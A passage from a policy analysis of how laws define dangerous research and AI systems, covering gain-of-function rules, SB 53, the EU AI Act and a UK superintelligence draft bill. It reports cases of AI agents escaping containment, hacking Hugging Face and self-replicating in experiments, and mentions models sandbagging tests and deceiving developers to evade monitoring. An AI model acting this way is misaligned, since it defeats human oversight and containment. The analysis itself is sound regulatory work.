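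The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days, as Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) recounts. The order, White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), covers research on infectious agents and toxins that "could result in significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes:

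- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- increasing its stability, transmissibility or ability to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The order therefore requires both a possible consequence and an intended or actual outcome. Proving "seek" requires evidence of the researcher's aims, and nobody can prove "achieve" until the experiment has worked. The wording does not cover a scientist who has good reason to expect a more dangerous virus but neither wants it nor has yet made it. In 2014, the phrase "reasonably anticipated" covered that scientist.

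In other respects the order was very broad. It did not define "significant societal consequences", and some of the outcomes it covered also result from routine work. For example, microbiologists often grow bacteria with an antibiotic to find the genes that make the bacteria resistant.

### Forty suspended projects

In June 2025 NIH (2025) announced that it would end or suspend projects that met the order's definition, and in July it suspended about 40. Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025) counts at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them, 12 of which were flagged under the outcome on resistance and detection. Most used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it.

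Treatment Action Group campaigns for tuberculosis research, so its opposition is unsurprising. But Reason (2025) reports that critics of gain-of-function research also faulted the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that the agencies' actions were "far broader than intended".

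In a post that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces, NIH says its leaders had asked staff to identify projects that "could potentially fall under" the definition. Staff did so, then shortened the list to the projects they judged really met it. NIH called this judgement inappropriate and ordered a pause for the full list. The definition already covered research that might have serious consequences, and the pause widened the scope to projects that might meet that definition.

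That much caution can be justified when a pause is brief, because a wrongly suspended project can restart. But this pause was long because the final decisions had to wait for the new policy, which was due in early September 2025 and came more than ten months late.

### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven similar outcomes and could have significant negative societal consequences. The phrase "substantial risk" closes the gap in the 2025 order. An independent body reviews research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes to check that it does not fall under the ban. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the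 first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research.

This structure is sensible, because a possible harm leads only to a review, while the ban requires something stronger. The boundary between the two is less clear. The policy does not define "substantial risk". It defines "has the potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But it describes the research that needs review with the phrase "could potentially result in", which a literal reader might interpret differently.

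The policy also relies heavily on the condition about societal consequences to limit its scope, because it replaces lists of pathogens with a definition of "biological agent" that includes microbes that spoil food. An experiment that helps a bread mould survive heat arguably increases the agent's stability, so only the lack of serious consequences keeps it outside the scope. The policy describes those consequences as "substantially negative" effects on areas such as public health, agriculture or the economy. It gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but sets no numerical threshold.

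Lipsitch was much less satisfied than he had been in 2024. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as expecting that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His complaint is more credible because he favours strict controls. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally.

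The policy handles changes during a project better. Researchers must keep evaluating their work, halt it if it may meet the definition of dangerous research, and notify the funder within 24 hours. Officials can therefore start with a prediction and correct it as results arrive, as long as the virus (or the AI agent, under a similar rule) is still in a sealed laboratory.

According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, implementation was due in mid-November 2026. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, but another gives them 180 days, which would end in mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system exist. The 40 projects were still on hold in September, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

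### Intended use in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, classifies chemicals by their intended purpose, which avoids the need to predict harm. It treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention defines a "toxic chemical" by its possible effect, as one whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm.

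A water company may therefore keep tanks of chlorine, but an army may not drop chlorine on a town. The treaty's lists of chemicals determine what companies must declare and what inspectors check, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals when used as weapons. Chlorine is on none of the lists. The Novichok nerve agents weren't listed either when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the general purpose criterion already made it a chemical weapon. The member states added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

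Intent is hard to prove, so the condition on types and quantities matters. A manufacturer of pen ink has a good reason to hold thiodiglycol, which is also used to make mustard gas. Holding far more than it needs to make ink would be evidence of another purpose.

The general purpose criterion would cover somebody who builds a self-copying agent to attack hospitals. Like an exception based on purpose, it would do little about an agent that spreads by accident or weights that a developer publishes for honest reasons. The consistency condition is easier to apply to AI because an official would not have to prove anybody's motives. For example, an official could question why an agent for translating documents has permission to rent servers when it has no obvious need to.

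### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk in AI law

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which refers to the businesses that build on a model, not to copies the model makes of itself.

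High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A weak model that copied itself well could therefore do great damage without posing systemic risk in this sense, unless the Commission designated it as having an equivalent impact. The definition's loose wording about effects causes few problems, because the compute threshold and the Commission's designations largely determine which models are covered. Providers can use the effects to identify which dangers to assess and reduce.

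California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and puts numbers on severity. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

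- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The numerical thresholds are clear, but it is uncertain how they apply to an agent that spreads. If an agent reaches 100,000 computers and does $11,000 of damage to each, the total is $1.1 billion. A court could treat the whole spread as one incident. It could also treat each infection as a separate incident, and then none of them would come near the threshold.

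SB 53's other main term, "critical safety incident", determines what developers must report to the state. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury, and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". These three kinds of incident require harm to have happened. A fourth, which does not, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

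If the two OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face injured nobody and did not deceive OpenAI in the way the law describes, a literal reading of SB 53 would not count their escape as a critical safety incident. This is a poor result for a law that mentions loss of control. SB 1047's clause on escaped weights, by contrast, required only a demonstrably higher risk of critical harm.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An agent that copies itself every two hours could complete 180 rounds of copying in 15 days.

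If Congress borrowed terms such as "material risk", courts would have more say over their meaning than they once did. In Loper Bright (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still authorise an agency to define a term, but it would have to do so expressly in the bill. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it concludes that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

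### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold replaces words such as "material" with a likelihood and a severity. American aviation guidance, for instance, sets a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies and regulators could use similar limits.

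Imagine a rule that forbids a release if the chance that an escaped agent kills more than 50 people within a year is above one in a million. An assessor could multiply four probabilities: that the agent tries to copy itself to outside computers, that it succeeds, that the copies spread faster than defenders remove them, and that the spread kills more than 50 people. Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. If experts can only place each one between 1% and 10%, the result lies between

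0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million and 0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000.

The release could be 100 times safer than the limit or 100 times more dangerous. A company that chose figures near the bottom of each range would pass without stating anything that experts could show to be false.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why such estimates are uncertain. AI has few past incidents, whereas aviation has a long record of flights and crashes to check its estimates against. Researchers also understand poorly why AI systems fail. The information needed is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps to make manipulation harder, but this would not reduce the uncertainty in an honest estimate.

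They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. In the example, a regulator might conclude that the risk becomes unacceptable once an agent copies itself in more than 1% of trials, and then test for that. The risk calculation would still influence the rule, but a developer could check whether it had complied.

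They also criticise companies for mostly considering whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that harm is, which can make limits too strict. This criticism is fair for hosted models but weaker for open weights, because a regulator who underestimates the likelihood cannot correct the mistake after release.

### Where effect-based definitions work best

The best argument for defining AI systems by their effects is that the definition still applies when the technology changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered a nerve agent that its lists omitted. An effect-based AI law could likewise cover a small distilled model, or an agent that passes its instructions to a different model instead of copying its own weights. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that risk thresholds let companies find new ways to reduce a risk without waiting for regulators to rewrite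 the required safeguards.

Effect-based definitions also suit liability, where a court judges damage that has already occurred. The hospitals in the earlier example would need to prove their losses, the model's contribution and whatever degree of fault the law required, but not that the agent had "self-replicated" in a technical sense. The prospect of paying damages can also make a developer more careful before release, which partly answers the objection that liability comes too late.

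That incentive is weakest where legislators may need it most. A company with $50 million in assets can pay at most 5% of a $1 billion loss, and an anonymous publisher may pay nothing. A developer can also argue that a stranger who fine-tuned the model caused the harm. Compulsory insurance would help cover losses that developers cannot pay, but insurers would have to set premiums using the same uncertain estimates.

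Incident reporting can use a broader definition than a ban, because an unnecessary report does little harm. A drafter could require a report whenever an AI system makes an unauthorised copy of itself outside its developer's control, even if the copy does no damage. Defenders might then hear about an escape while there were still few copies to remove, and regulators would gain some of the data that risk estimates now lack.

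## Combining tests, writing exemptions and keeping the definition current

Tests of capability, process and effect each miss some dangerous systems, so most AI bills use more than one. A definition covers fewer systems if they must meet every test than if meeting one is enough, and this choice affects the scope as much as the tests themselves do.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an amendment Alex Sobel proposed to a British cybersecurity bill before he introduced his own bill. The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system must meet all three conditions. An agent that escaped its developer and shut down every hospital in Britain would meet the first two but perhaps not the third. Sanders and Casar's summary joins its two tests, human-level ability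 and the capacity to disempower humanity, with "or", so a system needs to meet only one.

American drug law shows how an unclear joining word can cause a dispute. A federal statute of 1986 extends drug offences to "analogues" of banned drugs and lists three conditions: (a) a similar chemical structure; (b) a similar effect; or (c) a seller's claim or intention that the substance has such an effect. The list has an "or" before (c) but only a semicolon after (a), and prosecutors argued that any one condition was enough. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado observed that this reading might make alcohol and caffeine analogues, and it required a similar structure plus one of the other two conditions. Most courts have since agreed, but a drafter could have prevented the dispute by writing "(a) and either (b) or (c)".

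### What "and" and "or" do to the errors

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator must classify 1,050 systems, 50 of which a law is meant to cover. Test A, a replication trial, misses 20% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 1,000. Test B, an expert estimate of possible harm, misses 30% and wrongly flags 20%.

If the two tests' errors are independent, both tests miss a dangerous system 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so an "or" rule misses 3 of the 50. An "and" rule catches a dangerous system only if both tests do, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time, so it misses 22.

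| Rule | Missed, errors independent | Wrongly covered, errors independent | Missed, correlation 0.5 | Wrongly covered, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| B alone | 15 | 200 | 15 | 200 |
| A and B | 22 | 20 | 17 | 80 |
| A or B | 3 | 280 | 8 | 220 |

If the tests' errors are independent, the "or" rule misses 19 fewer dangerous systems than the "and" rule but wrongly covers 260 more harmless ones. The "or" rule is the better choice if missing one dangerous system is worse than wrongly covering about 14 harmless ones. That trade-off seems easy to accept if the restriction only briefly delays an irreversible release, but much harder if the 280 developers of wrongly covered systems face prison.

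The last two columns show what happens when the tests tend to fail on the same systems. If a and b are the two tests' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If the two tests' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the chance that both miss a dangerous system rises from 6% to about 15%, so the "or" rule protects less well than it appears to. The "and" rule wrongly covers four times as many harmless systems. Errors are likely to be correlated if the experts in test B base their estimate on the replication trial, or if a model deliberately underperforms whenever it detects a test. A drafter gains more from two tests that fail for different reasons, such as a replication trial and an inspection of the training records.

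Using a cheaper test to filter systems for a more expensive one has the same effect on scope as joining the two with "and". If only the systems that test A flags go on to test B, experts examine 140 systems instead of 1,050, but they never see the 10 dangerous systems that A missed, so the filter should be loose. If a looser version missed only 2% of dangerous systems and flagged 40% of harmless ones, experts would examine 449 systems, and the whole procedure would miss about 16 dangerous systems instead of 22. It would also wrongly cover 80 harmless systems instead of 20.

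A presumption changes who has to produce the evidence. A regulator could presume that any agent able to rent and control servers is self-propagating unless its developer shows that it failed to spread in 299 consecutive attempts, the number needed to rule out a 1% success rate. This works for licensing a system's release, because the developer has the system and can run the trials. But in a criminal trial, a presumption can mean that the accused goes to prison because the evidence was unclear.

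### The British bill's four terms

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under a rule that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI had published the bill a day earlier (*UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, MLex, 2026). The bill's central definition, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, differs from the one in ControlAI's May draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The change probably has no effect, because British statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural. The bill also keeps the May draft's main parts: the ban, the controls on precursors and a duty to seek an international agreement.

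The May draft builds its scope from four terms.

| Term | Test | Who completes the definition | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI system | Can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities | Courts | Ban on development, deployment and operation |
| Precursor resource | A measurable and essential input, such as computing power | Home Secretary | Suppliers keep records of customers and report suspicions |
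| Precursor skill | A capability that suggests superintelligence is near | Home Secretary | Developers take precautions against improving it |
| Precursor accelerant | A research objective that would make superintelligence much more likely | Home Secretary | A separate offence with the same penalties |

Each precursor term sets conditions that must all be met. A skill, for example, counts only if greater proficiency in it suggests that superintelligence is near and the Home Secretary has listed it in regulations. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list four skills but sets no deadline, so a reluctant government could leave the list empty for some time.

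The draft works more as if the terms were joined by "or". Under section 7, facilitating the development of an ASI system includes any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a listed skill. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks so that the clients can fix the flaws. On a literal reading, the company commits the main offence even if the model poses no threat to national security. Section 7 also bars the company from arguing in its defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or was an adjunct to other research.

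In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel argues for acting this early because, he says, nobody will control a superintelligent AI once it exists. If he is right, a ban that depends on proof of the final effect comes too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes two restrictions, one on the scale of AI training and one on dangerous research. The research restriction could still apply to a developer that learned to make progress with less computing power.

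Timandra Harkness (UnHerd, 2026) calls attempts to prevent increasingly autonomous AI futile. She prefers laws for specific applications and infrastructure that can withstand unforeseen problems. Better defences would slow a self-propagating agent, but they would not address Sobel's worry about a system that can overcome them. A government can strengthen defences and restrict AI systems at the same time. The overlap between the listed skills and ordinary security work is a stronger objection because it does not depend on any prediction about superintelligence.

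The list also omits self-replication, although Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be capable of "replicating itself", according to Pinsent Masons. The four listed skills are attacking computer systems, manipulating people, obtaining money and developing high-risk technology. An agent that got better at copying itself to free servers might not improve at any of them. The Home Secretary could add self-replication later, with Parliament's approval.

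### "Independently" and "material improvement"

A listed skill counts only if the AI system can exercise it "independently", a word the draft defines well. A system acts independently if human involvement is nominal, if people only supply resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or if they otherwise lack meaningful control over the material steps. An agent that pays a stranger to pass an identity check is therefore independent, and so is one whose user names a target and leaves the rest to the agent. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a developer could not escape it by adding an approval button that the agent can work without.

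"Material improvement" is much weaker. Section 13 defines the term by relying on an expert's judgement, but only "for the purposes of this section". Section 7, which creates the main offence, and section 8, which contains the presumption about recklessness, use the term without that definition. A court might borrow section 13's definition, but the draft does not require it to.

None of these sections gives a baseline either. A new company's first model might hack only as well as the best models did two years earlier, but an expert could call that a meaningful increase because the company started from nothing. A leading laboratory could improve its model's hacking score by 3% at a time. An expert might find no single step meaningful, but ten steps compound to about 34%. A drafter could deal with both cases by measuring every system against a fixed reference score.

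Section 8 does not specify whether the accused can rebut the presumption. The next subsection, on people who ignore the required precautions, allows "evidence to the contrary", so a judge could conclude that the drafters deliberately left those words out of the first presumption.

### The misnumbered references

ControlAI had support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. But the May draft contains several other wrong cross-references besides the one that fails to link the fine for ignoring precautions to any offence.

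Two of the errors affect the offence of automating AI research. Section 6 defines "material autonomy" for the purposes of subsection (3), but subsection (3) is the definition itself and the phrase appears in subsection (2). The section also requires a vote in Parliament on regulations under subsection (5), although the power to add new research objectives is in subsection (4). Both references would be right if the sentence now labelled paragraph (c) were a separate subsection, so automatic numbering probably caused the errors.

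The draft, read literally, lets a minister add a research objective, and with it a possible life sentence, without any vote in Parliament, because Section 39 by default lets regulations stand unless Parliament objects. The House of Commons last annulled regulations that way in 1979. British courts can correct an obvious drafting mistake, but they are more reluctant to do so in a criminal statute.

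Other errors are less serious. Section 25 allows inspections of people with duties under section 12(9), but that section only gives the minister a power and imposes no duties on anyone else. Section 34 refers to section 36 for the definition of "reporting period", but the definition is in section 35.

### Exemptions for safety research

ControlAI's draft has no exemption for safety research. Testers often remove a model's refusals and fine-tune it on the task being tested to find out the most it can do, and this may materially improve a listed skill. They could then face the same charge as someone who builds a hacking tool for criminals.

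A blanket exemption would also be a mistake. PoliticsHome reports that the OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face escaped while the company was testing them. An exemption for tests would therefore have covered the event that alarmed legislators. Almost any laboratory could also describe its work as safety research, because learning why an agent fails to copy itself helps both to prevent replication and to improve it.

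A safer exemption would depend on facts that an inspector can check. The testers would register the work beforehand, use a sealed network, limit the number of copies, and delete or secure the modified weights afterwards. If containment failed, they would lose the exemption and have to report the failure.

People report accidents more readily if they do not expect to be prosecuted. ControlAI's draft provides for a self-reporting scheme for this reason. However, the Act would start three months after royal assent, while the minister would have six months to create the scheme, so researchers could be exposed to prosecution for up to three months without its protection.

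### Exemptions for defence and small developers

Legislators often exempt defence. The EU AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Without the word "exclusively", a company could exempt a commercial product by selling one copy to an army.

But a self-propagating program built for military use can still spread beyond military networks. Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

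The bans and precautions in Parts 2 and 3 of ControlAI's draft apply to the Crown, meaning the government itself, and so to the armed forces. Part 4, which covers penalties and inspections, has no clause applying it to the Crown, and British statutes normally bind the Crown only through express words or necessary implication. The draft would therefore forbid the armed forces to build an ASI system but might give inspectors no power to enter their laboratories. A compromise would exempt sealed military research from public reporting but not from containment rules, and would have officials with security clearance carry out the inspections.

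Small developers are exempted for a different reason, that a start-up may be unable to afford the paperwork. But revenue and computing budgets are poor guides to whether an agent can spread, as the Fudan team showed with a model that runs on a personal computer. A large company could also pay an independent start-up to do its riskiest work. And small developers could pose more risk in total because there are so many of them. Suppose each of 10 large developers has a 1% chance per year of letting a self-propagating agent escape, and each of 2,000 small ones has a 0.05% chance. On average, the large developers would cause one escape every ten years and the small ones one every year.

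Legislators could exempt small developers from fees and routine reports while still requiring a replication test before release. A public laboratory could run that test for them for free.

### Derivatives

A restriction on a model achieves little if a small change to the file takes the model outside the law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is an easy way to allocate duties between companies. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

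The one-third rule has serious weaknesses as a test of danger. The allowance grows with the model, so a company could use almost 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ and stay under the limit. That is almost ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk in a new model. Several companies could also modify a model in turn. If five each add 30% of the original compute, they add one and a half times that compute in total, but none crosses the line if officials count each company's share separately. Averaging the weights of two models can also combine their abilities with almost no training compute.

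ControlAI's draft has the opposite problem. After a conviction, its forfeiture clause requires a court to order the destruction of derivatives of the weights, training data and source code, but it does not define "derivatives". If the developer trained its system on a public collection of web pages, other people's models trained on the same pages would arguably count as derivatives, though the condition that an item be relevant to the offence might exclude them. The clause also covers hardware and makes no exception for innocent owners, so a court might have to order the destruction of servers that the developer only rented.

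A workable rule for derivatives would depend on the status of the original system. A derivative of a covered system would stay covered until tests showed that it had lost the dangerous capability. A derivative of an approved system would keep its approval unless somebody removed its safeguards, trained it on tasks related to replication, or gave it tools for controlling servers. Most people who fine-tune a model to write in their company's style would not need a new test.

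A rule covering distilled models needs a further condition, because the web now contains so much AI-written text that almost every new model imitates older ones to some extent. The law could cover only developers that deliberately collected a restricted model's answers for training. Investigators could look for evidence in the records of whoever hosted the restricted model, but those records might not exist if its weights were open.

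### Keeping the definition current

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends leaving most technical details, such as thresholds and evaluation metrics, to competent and well-resourced authorities instead of fixing them in an Act.

| Method | Main advantage | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial regulations | Fast | A minister can widen or empty the class with little scrutiny | Precursor skills in ControlAI's draft |
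| Technical annex | Clear numbers or lists | It goes out of date if nobody has to revise it | EU limits for edited plants |
| Expert panel | Technical knowledge | Members may have ties to industry, and ministers may ignore them | Advisory board in the Sanders and Casar bill |
| Expiry date | Forces a review | The restriction lapses by accident | Emergency directions in ControlAI's draft |

Ministers sometimes prefer to avoid a precise definition. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed giving itself very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such a power does not go out of date easily, but companies would struggle to predict what the government might demand. That unpredictability may be tolerable for inspections, but not for a criminal offence.

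An expert panel is more useful if its advice has a legal consequence. Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office that a model may pose systemic risk, and this alert can lead the Commission to designate it as a systemic-risk model. The board in Sanders and Casar's summary only gives advice.

Expiry dates are risky in restrictions on systems that nobody can recall. The US ban on certain assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, and a similar lapse of even a week could give a developer time to publish a model. An expiry date makes more sense for an order against one company. ControlAI's draft limits emergency directions to six months, and the minister can renew one only after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons. Legislators could set a date to review the definition and keep the old wording in force until they agree on a replacement.

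British drug law combines several of these methods. After consulting an expert council, a minister can ban a new drug by a temporary order that takes effect at once. The order lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 40 days, and it lasts at most a year while the experts consider a permanent ban. An AI law could use this procedure to add a capability to its definition quickly, and a slower one to remove it.

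### Delegation after Loper Bright

In the United States, the wording of such a delegation has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, although they may give weight to its expertise. If Congress has delegated the power to define a term, judges check whether the agency stayed within that power and gave proper reasons.

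Suppose Congress restricts AI that "copies itself to another computer", and an agent copies itself between two containers on the same server, as in the Fudan tests. An agency rules that each container counts as a computer. If the statute contains only that phrase, a judge decides afresh whether a container is a computer, and courts in different parts of the country may disagree for years. If the statute adds "as the agency defines by rule", the judge only has to decide whether Congress allowed the agency to define a computer that way.

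Even when Congress has expressly delegated authority to an agency, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation before the agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. A rule covering all open-weight models would probably raise such a question. Congress should therefore decide whether to restrict systems that can spread on their own, systems that are hard to recall, or both. It could leave the number of trials, the pass mark and the choice of agent software to the agency.

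### When to leave AI undefined

The handbook by Cavello and colleagues ends with a chapter by Nicholas Garcia on when not to define AI. Garcia would first ask whether a law's aim depends on a system being AI. Discrimination and unsafe products, for example, are older than AI, and a law against them can apply to any tool. He also warns that laws written around one technology fit later ones poorly. American telecommunications law was written around telephone circuits, so data networks were hard to classify when they appeared.

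Garcia sees the persistent difficulty of defining AI as a sign that it is not a stable category. He points out that other terms, such as "developer" or "high-risk system", often determine most of a law's scope and may sometimes be enough on their own.

This advice works well for much of self-propagation. A statute could forbid anyone to run a program on an open network if it makes working copies of itself on computers without their owners' consent. This would cover both WannaCry and an AI agent that hijacks servers, and no court would have to decide whether either was intelligent. To cover an agent that pays for its servers but not ordinary cloud software, a drafter would have to describe what makes the agent different, such as choosing for itself where to copy itself and how to pay.

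The advice to keep rules technology-neutral works badly for systems that are hard to recall. Nobody can recall a published novel or a free word processor either, so a technology-neutral ban on irreversible release would cover almost everything people publish online.

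## Three draft definitions applied to eight cases

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent the release of AI systems that can spread on their own and cannot be recalled. This aim gives a reason to restrict only systems with both properties. The law forbids releasing a "covered system" without a licence, so its reach depends on how it defines that term. The three definitions below, one from each family, are illustrations, not model law.

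- Capability draft: an AI system that can create a working copy of itself on another computer without human supervision.
- Process draft: an AI system built on a model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations.
- Effect draft: an AI system that could cause serious damage after its developer has lost control of it.

The capability draft closely follows the definition of self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on AI safety tests. The process draft uses the threshold from S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill whose scope depends on computing power alone.

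### The eight cases

A hosted model without tools only answers questions. Its provider can withdraw it, and governments rely on this ability. For example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

A hosted agent starts sub-agents on its owner's account to divide up a long task. This is usually harmless, but Axios reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that depend on weights on the company's servers still stop when the company switches off the model, so a law does not need to cover them to achieve its aim.

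In a cloud service, an AI agent watches the load and adds copies of itself on its owner's machines when demand rises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested agents in roughly this situation and measured self-replication risk by how often they completed the sequence.

The conventional worm is Shai-Hulud, which had no reported AI model. It stole software developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports over 500 infected packages. The restriction's aim concerns AI, so this worm is a matter for computer crime law. California's statute, as Justia publishes it, also lets the owners of damaged computers sue.

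Some malware queries a hosted model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Any remaining copies would be ordinary malware, with no model, so the restriction's aim does not require covering this case either.

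Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is an example of a public open-weight model. In the Palisade Research study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy there. This model failed in all 25 attempts, not counting one refusal. It is hard to recall, but if we assume for now that it cannot spread on its own, the restriction is not meant to cover it.

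The derivative is a hypothetical case in which somebody spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning Qwen3.5-35B-A3B until it can copy itself repeatedly, and then wants to publish it. The restriction clearly has to cover this model to achieve its aim.

The replication experiment is a real one, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and it ran on a sealed network of 33 machines. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to about 20 machines on average, and one line of copies reached a seventh generation. The restriction's aim requires covering the worm, because nobody could stop it from a central point after a release, but gives no reason to forbid the sealed experiment.

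### Results

We assume that the hosted models in the first, second and fifth rows took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and that the other models took less. This is a safe assumption for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so training it on even 100 trillion tokens would take only 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A question mark means that a court could reasonably decide the other way.

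| Case | Aim requires covering it | Capability draft | Process draft | Effect draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model without tools | No | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Hosted agent with sub-agents | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud service that adds copies | No | Yes? | No | No |
| Conventional worm | No | No | No | No |
| Malware that queries a hosted model | No | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
| Public open-weight model | No | No? | No | Yes |
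| Fine-tuned derivative | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worm in a sealed experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrongly covered | | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Missed | | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The process draft has the fewest disputed entries and the most errors. An official could apply it easily, but it misses both systems the law is meant to stop.

The capability draft has the fewest errors but the most disputes. It would wrongly cover no systems if courts decided every question mark in the drafter's favour, and four if they decided every one against the drafter.

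The eight cases illustrate how the drafts work but do not measure error rates, because they were hand-picked and include many borderline systems. Adding ten ordinary chatbots built on very large models would raise the process draft's count of wrongly covered cases from 3 to 13 without a change to its wording. Only two of the eight cases belong in the class, which is too few to show that a draft rarely misses anything. A definition that missed half of all dangerous systems would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time.

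### The words behind the disputed entries

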